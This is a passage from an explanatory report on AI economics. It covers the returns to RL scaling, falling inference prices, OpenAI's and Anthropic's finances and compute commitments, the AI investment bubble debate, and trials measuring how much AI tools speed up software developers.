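RL still gave good returns in 2024 and 2025 because developers had been doing so little of it. The table shows total training compute, as a multiple of pretraining compute, each time RL compute grows tenfold. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase helps about as much as tripling the length of the model's answers.

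| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. That November, Ord wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected RL to bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before it became too expensive, after which developers would have to rely on longer answers.

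That prospect worries him because longer answers, unlike training, add to the cost of every use.

The same fact can also be a reason to do more RL. Suppose a developer has spent $100 million on pretraining and $100 million on RL. Another tenfold increase in RL would cost $900 million more. Tripling the length of the answers would bring the same benefit without extra training, but would triple the inference bill. If running the model over its lifetime would otherwise cost $450 million, tripling that also adds $900 million, so the two routes cost the same. For a more heavily used model, extra RL is cheaper, as long as it doesn't itself make the answers much longer.

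#### How much a model can learn from each token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers a partial explanation for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Finding out which of about 100,000 possible tokens comes next provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, or a million on tasks that take a person an hour or more.

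That result provides one bit at most. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Using RL to make an already good model highly reliable could therefore be especially expensive.

Ord warns against reading too much into these numbers. They are upper limits on what a model can learn, and scoring partial success would raise the limit for RL. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always useful, whereas much of the text on the web is of little value.

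He suspects the main consequence will be narrower abilities. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found many skills that OpenAI did not know about. If RL mostly improves the tasks that developers choose to train on, such discoveries should become rarer. The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview are only a partial counterexample, because they are closely related to the programming that Anthropic trained for.

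### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that longer answers are often a more efficient use of compute than more RL when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. It adds that RL also enables models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. For those tasks, there is no meaningful exchange rate between RL compute and inference compute.

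Epoch AI thinks the evidence for the figure of 10,000 is too limited. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. He has since found a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range but don't show how much compute OpenAI used.

Another objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. Epoch AI cites a controlled study of RL scaling in which a method called Scaled RL gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, a widely used algorithm. If the slope in Ord's calculation doubled, the required increase in compute would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times, the same as for inference. The study used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the difference may not persist at their scale. Still, it shows that o1's curve is a poor guide to the returns from RL in general, particularly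 since OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was such a small part of the total.

Epoch AI also disputes how long the higher inference costs last. Once a large model can solve a problem, developers can train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation). They can also train models to reason more briefly, and better software and newer chips lower the cost of each token. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. At that rate, the cost would fall fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough overall estimate of five to ten times.

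Ord and Epoch AI partly measure different things. Ord looks at what the newest abilities cost when they first appear, and Epoch AI at what the same abilities cost a year or two later. Customers who can wait benefit from the falling price, but a developer that has to offer the best model available keeps paying the higher price.

### Why estimates of falling prices conflict

The largest changes are in prices per token. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year. Epoch AI found that the token price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

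A price per token can mislead, though, because reasoning models use many more tokens. A model at half the price per token costs five times as much per answer if it writes ten times as many tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by their price. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

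For those models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the plausible range included no fall.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose by 3 to 18 times a year, although this range rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If a given amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one. The benchmarks did not change, so developers were spending more on the same questions, not on larger tasks.

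Some of the apparent progress in benchmark scores came from this extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among the models that offered the best value, but only doubled each year when cost was held constant. The difference was much smaller on competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified.

#### The cheapest model and the average model

In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a larger study of the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimated that the cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. For example, an early-2025 version of OpenAI's o3 scored 81% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

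That example is equivalent to an 80-fold fall a year, approximately, which is much faster than the average, perhaps because prices fall fastest for new abilities. On average, the cost of reaching a score fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first achieved it, and by 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. If they are right, part of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper production.

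Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a far lower figure by treating AI services as a statistics office might. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, scored each model's capability from its benchmark results, and estimated how the price per token changed for a constant level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%.

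| What the estimate tracks | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Token price for a fixed score (Epoch AI) | falls 9- to 900-fold |
| Cost per question for a fixed score (Emberson and Roodman) | falls 13-fold |
| Cost of a benchmark run for a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Token price at constant capability, all models on sale (Zhu) | falls 1.7-fold |
| Token price of the same model (Zhu) | falls 1.1-fold |
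| Cost of a benchmark run with the best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | rises 3- to 18-fold |

The studies differ mainly because Emberson and Roodman track the price paid by a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages the prices of all models on sale, including those that offer poor value. The choice of model greatly affects the cost. On the data-analysis tasks in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task and one running on GLM, a Chinese model family, cost about $0.055. That is about a 150-fold difference, though the cheapest model may not do the job as well.

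Bargain hunting doesn't explain everything, since the per-token price of even the cheapest listings for above-average models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% a year. The period also matters, because all of the decline in Zhu's index came in 2025, mostly in a few months when cheap new models arrived. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Training on test questions may have exaggerated some of the falls in price. Newer, cheaper models that have seen a benchmark's questions can match older models' scores without being as capable. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks the study could check behaved differently for models from different years, which is consistent with some models having seen the questions. Without those six, the yearly fall in price was only 29% to 32%, depending on the statistical method.

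Customers ultimately care about the price of a finished task. Zhu published a result on this in August 2026 but withdrew it in November because the data could not support it. The revised estimates range from a yearly fall of 38% to a yearly rise of 120%, and none is distinguishable from no change. The study had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's study, so it doesn't contradict their finding.

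### Algorithmic efficiency and the case for small models

Prices also fall because models need less compute for the same result, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this effect using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models for customers, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. The lowest price for reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware became about 30% cheaper each year, and after removing that effect, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year.

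The margin of error is wide, from about 1.5-fold to nearly sevenfold on GPQA Diamond. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the improvement on that test disappeared. Their definition of efficiency is also broad, including better training data and distillation as well as better algorithms. Their estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model, so it can't replace the threefold improvement in training methods assumed in the ECI example above.

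Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that size is a poor guide to ability because smaller models overtake larger ones. There is plenty of evidence that they do. For example, Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher, and LLaMA outperformed the larger GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

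In most such cases, though, a newer small model beats an older large one. This shows that methods and data improved, but it doesn't show that making a model larger has stopped helping, with everything else equal. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium prices, while more expensive closed models had most of the lowest error rates.

Some of the progress in small models may also come from large ones. Distillation trains a model to imitate a capable one, so someone has to pay for the capable model first. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that matches last year's best score may therefore be worse than last year's best model in ordinary use.

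## Company revenue, investment and cash flow

Falling prices for a given level of ability help customers but make it harder for developers to earn back what they spend on each new model. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge developers' finances mainly from leaks and selective announcements. Then Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, and in November it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

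### From customer to chip maker

A customer pays a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use its models. The laboratory pays a cloud company, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, for computing power. The cloud company buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which pays a manufacturer such as TSMC to make them. The table uses invented figures to show how $100 moves along this chain.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Left for wages, other costs and profit |
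|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Cloud company | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Chip designer | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Chip manufacturer | $10 | – | $10 |
| Total | $200 | | $100 |

The four companies together report $200 of revenue, although customers spent only $100. Adding up the last column instead avoids counting the same dollar twice.

A laboratory can pay its suppliers more than it receives from customers. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 but paid Microsoft roughly $17.2 billion for cloud services and research support, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. That is $1.32 for every dollar of revenue, and investors had to make up the difference. Cloud revenue can therefore rise quickly without a matching rise in what users pay for AI.

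Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $25, Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and an expense of $25. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, which here would be $75, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Comparing the two companies' revenues therefore somewhat exaggerates Anthropic's lead.

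### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI is private, but Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) published figures from its audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives more detail from the same documents. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from press reports of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises. The best evidence for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its November amendment. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the latest quarterly figures.

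| Company and period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.7 | −8.8 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | about 6.7 | −10.1, adjusted | Press reports |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about 10 | −10.9, adjusted | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2024 | about 0.4 | – | Worked out from 2025 growth |
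| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | – | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | +1.0 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | −0.6 | Amended prospectus |

Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. OpenAI's adjusted figures leave out the value of shares it gives to staff. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts the value of those shares at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it raises the loss per dollar of revenue from about $1.09 to $1.35.

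Headlines about Anthropic often gave a far larger loss of $104 billion in nine months. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $94.3 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company even though it did not spend the money.

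#### Run rates

OpenAI announced revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*, much more than in its audited accounts. The announced figures are run rates, which scale revenue from a recent short period up to a full year. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month, or nearly $24 billion a year, but it had earned much less in earlier months.

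A run rate is useful for a fast-growing company but easy to get wrong. In September 2026, reports based on unnamed sources put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. In October the company gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion supports the lower figure. If sales grew steadily by 50% over the quarter and continued at that pace, October's revenue would be equivalent to about $52 billion a year.

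#### The cost of serving customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge customers more than it costs to run the models for them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. OpenAI had 43 cents of each dollar left after serving costs in 2025, and spent all of it on sales and marketing. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the two companies may classify free use differently.

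Toby Ord worried that longer answers would make each use of a model expensive, but so far customers have paid well over what each use costs. Research is a much larger expense. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue.

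### Slower growth at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up about 50% from the previous quarter, after growth of about 140% earlier in the year. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, describes the hysteria that followed on social media, where one popular commenter declared "It's over." The amended prospectus later gave slightly different figures. The table adds what they imply about compute.

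| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added ($ billion) | Compute cost ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 132% | 2.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | 6.8 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | 5.4 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's percentage growth slowed in the third quarter, and it added less revenue than in the second. But it still added $5.4 billion, more than it earned in the whole of 2025, whereas at a plateau it would have added almost nothing. The earlier pace could not have lasted anyway. Olson calculates that even 50% growth a quarter would multiply sales about 130-fold in three years. Starting from the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, sales would reach nearly $9 trillion a year.

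Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would still have been only about 52%.

Competition is a more likely cause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had a poor quarter compared with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the same three months, so some spending may have shifted to it from Anthropic. Anthropic also depends on a few large buyers. Its five biggest customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

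Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This is some evidence against saturation, but a year-on-year comparison would take a while to show that customers had recently stopped spending more. One quarter is too little to tell whether the slowdown was temporary or the start of saturation.

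#### Why a plateau would be dangerous

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $447.5 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. The commitments for that year are slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

The commitments average about $105 billion a year over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. In the first nine months of 2026, compute costs equalled 57% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep that share constant, the company would need average revenue of about $185 billion a year, or 2.7 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Growth of 20% a quarter, less than half the latest quarterly rate, would bring revenue to that level in about a year and a half. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the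 average annual commitments would exceed it by more than half.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could withstand a bad year. But it may have little freedom to cancel its computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

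### Spending by the cloud companies

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta build most of this capacity at their own expense. A Financial Times count made after first-quarter results put their combined capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) at $410 billion in 2025 and planned spending at about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. An analysis by Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, reported by NDTV Profit, gives an expected total of more than $1.04 trillion for 2027. That would be at least 43% above the $725 billion, which implies slower growth than in 2026.

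Cloud sales are also growing fast. In the September quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Yet Jefferies reports negative cash flow of $35 billion at Amazon and $9 billion at Alphabet, presumably meaning free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. By this measure, both companies were spending more than their large, profitable businesses brought in.

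#### Depreciation

Capital expenditure reduces a company's cash straight away but its reported profit only gradually. Accountants divide the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it, and call each year's share depreciation. In the simplest method,

yearly depreciation = purchase cost / years of useful life.

If equipment costing $725 billion lasts five years, depreciation is $145 billion a year. The owner also pays for power, staff and interest. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that power, staff and other running costs take half of the revenue.

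| Useful life | Depreciation per year | Yearly revenue needed to recover the purchase cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $242 billion | $483 billion |
| 4 years | $181 billion | $363 billion |
| 5 years | $145 billion | $290 billion |
| 6 years | $121 billion | $242 billion |

Assuming the equipment lasts six years instead of five would raise reported profit by $24 billion a year without bringing in any cash. If better chips made it obsolete after three years, the owners would need two-thirds more revenue each year to recover its cost than with a five-year life. Borrowing the whole sum and repaying it in five equal yearly instalments would cost about $167 billion a year at 5% interest and about $182 billion at 8%.

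Two other details reduce AI's yearly depreciation. The $725 billion includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary servers. If a quarter of the spending were for such purposes, AI's share of the yearly depreciation would fall from $145 billion to $109 billion. Buildings and power connections also last much longer than chips. If they made up 40% of the $725 billion and lasted 20 years, while everything else lasted five, yearly depreciation would be about $102 billion.

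But each year's purchases add to the depreciation from earlier years. If the equipment is depreciated over five years, spending in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would together produce about $435 billion of depreciation a year. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $108 billion a year, part of which goes to staff and other expenses. The two laboratories don't have to cover the whole amount, because the cloud companies have other customers and Meta uses its equipment mainly for its own advertising and apps. Even so, AI revenue has to keep growing quickly for investment on this scale to pay off.

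### The dispute over a bubble

In November 2026 Wood warned that rising borrowing costs and strained cash flows might end the AI investment boom sooner than expected. Since October, the extra interest lenders demanded on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, compared with safer debt, had risen. The price of insuring against a default by Oracle or CoreWeave, which both rent out computing power, had jumped. CoreWeave's borrowing cost on one $3.1 billion financing rose from 7.62% to 8.36%.

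Other companies are also seeking large sums. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with compute, has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

Wood also compares the boom with the dot-com bubble. US investment in software and information-processing equipment reached 5.35% of national output in September, above the previous record of 4.46% in December 2000. This is a reason for concern, but on its own it is weak evidence of a bubble, because the economy relies far more on software and computers than it did in 2000.

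#### Suppliers that finance their customers

If a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on computing power from the designer's chips, some of it returns to the designer as revenue. The designer's sales then look stronger, even though no user has paid for anything.

Anthropic's listing included a deal of this kind, in which AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or sell computing power. Their purchases made up about a quarter of the $107.3 billion Anthropic raised, so most of the demand for its shares came from other investors. The $26 billion is also only 3% of Anthropic's spending commitments, so its suppliers could not finance them for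 long at that rate.

The greater danger may be that the companies are financially linked. Amazon and Google each have a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic ran into trouble, those stakes would lose value and both companies would sell less to one of their largest customers.

#### Cheaper open models

Companies can avoid the laboratories' prices by running open-weight models. A September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research found that these models accounted for more than a third of business token use, up from 23% a year earlier. Olson adds that Microsoft and Meta, both major Anthropic customers, have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems.

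Sales of closed models can grow even as their share of tokens falls. If total use doubled while their share fell from 77% to 66%, their use would still rise by about 70%. Open models also need chips and data centres, so cloud companies can profit from them. The threat is mainly to laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for the research behind each new model and could lose the ability to charge a premium for the model.

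#### Demand and supply

The strongest evidence against a bubble is that customers want more than the companies can provide. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A company selling shares has an incentive to say this, but Anthropic's spending supports the claim. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. These purchases were the main reason for its operating loss, along with $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

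Growth in cloud revenue is less conclusive, because some of it comes from laboratories spending their investors' money. Anthropic's revenue covered nearly all its operating costs in the third quarter, so its customers could pay for most of the computing power it used. OpenAI's operating costs were more than twice its revenue, which means investors paid for a large part of its cloud bill.

Greater efficiency may also help. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model lowered the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, without reducing the company's profit margin. However, Olson cites a Citadel Securities chart showing that computing power has become more expensive while token prices have fallen. A laboratory gains only if the compute needed for each task falls faster than the price it can charge.

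Investors' response to Anthropic's IPO has been mixed. The company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including shares it had yet to issue, below the $2 trillion that investors had discussed in early October. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This shows that investors are still willing to finance a leading laboratory, but it doesn't rule out a bubble.

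Investors could lose heavily even if demand for AI keeps growing. Olson recalls the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years, which eventually came into use, but too late for many of their investors. Demand has much less time to catch up when a chip becomes obsolete in five years.

### The return on the latest dollar

Anthropic's accounts seem to show a steep fall in the marginal return on compute. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its compute costs rose by about $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or roughly $3.15 for each extra dollar of compute. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by only $1.25 for each extra dollar of compute.

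However, the calculation compares revenue with the cost of compute that went mostly to research and training, which may lead to sales only when Anthropic releases a later model. The company links its earlier improvement in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The third-quarter figure also includes the expensive short-term contracts, so compute costs rose faster than computing power did.

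Some spending also protects existing revenue instead of adding to it. If Anthropic spends $1 billion on a new model and its sales stay the same, the model has still more than paid for itself if customers would otherwise have moved $3 billion of business to OpenAI. To work out the return, an investor would have to know what Anthropic would have earned without the model, and no company's accounts contain that figure.

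## Workplace trials, company surveys and national statistics

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shows what customers will pay for language models, but not how much they gain. Researchers have tried to measure that gain by timing people at work, surveying companies, and looking for an effect in corporate accounts and national statistics. The most detailed studies are of software developers, who adopted the tools early and whose work leaves a dated record of every change.

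### METR's trials with experienced developers

In the first half of 2025 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025: *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use other tools or none.

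The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because they already knew their million-line codebases well. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. An earlier trial at Google gave the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development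 speed?*, timed 96 engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a change of zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

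METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. For example, if AI halves the time on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25% when all the tasks are equally long. But a developer who submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

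The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Technical workers' own estimates are far higher. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. The first trial is a good reason to discount such answers, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped. METR's staff, who knew about that mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

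Even an accurate measure of time saved can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff completed tasks with the coding agent Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it, but cautioned that their overall productivity rose much less. If an agent takes one hour to make a chart that would have taken a person ten, it has saved nine hours only if someone would otherwise have made the chart.

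### A company that tried to double its output

Work records avoid the problem of unwilling participants, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it goes into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

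The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed.

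| What the estimate compares | Output with AI as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| All active developers, early 2025 and April 2026 | 2.09 (raw increase) |
| Each developer before and after adoption, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes common to the whole company each month | 1.46 |
| Only against developers who had not yet adopted, averaged over all months since adoption | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

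He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. Neither of the last two figures is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Both are probably too low, because the methods treat the company's steep rise in early 2026 as an effect of the date rather than of AI. But developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Developers may game a public target, for example by splitting one change into three, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers worked only about one more day a month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and was roughly double its original level after nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's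 experience with mature projects.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. This somewhat overstates the fall in returns, because developers were also using Cursor in 2025 and the figures leave out its cost. If the extra spending caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45. The extra $814 a month is small next to a developer's salary, so the tools could be worth buying even with such steeply diminishing returns, provided that the additional pull requests were valuable.

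### Why faster writing need not mean more software

Someone has to check code before a company can use it, and AI may speed up writing code much more than checking it. Suppose a team has 120 working hours a week, and each change takes eight hours to write and four to review.

| Situation | Hours to write | Hours to review | Changes finished per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 | 4 | 10 |
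| AI halves writing time, and writers can help with reviews | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| AI halves writing time, but only 40 hours of reviewing are available | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| AI halves writing time, but its code takes longer to check | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| AI makes writing instant, and everyone reviews | 0 | 4 | 30 |

In the third row, the writers produce 20 changes a week and the reviewers still review only ten, so a fast tool doesn't raise output and the backlog grows by ten changes a week. Even if writing were instant, output would only triple, because every change would still need four hours of someone's attention.

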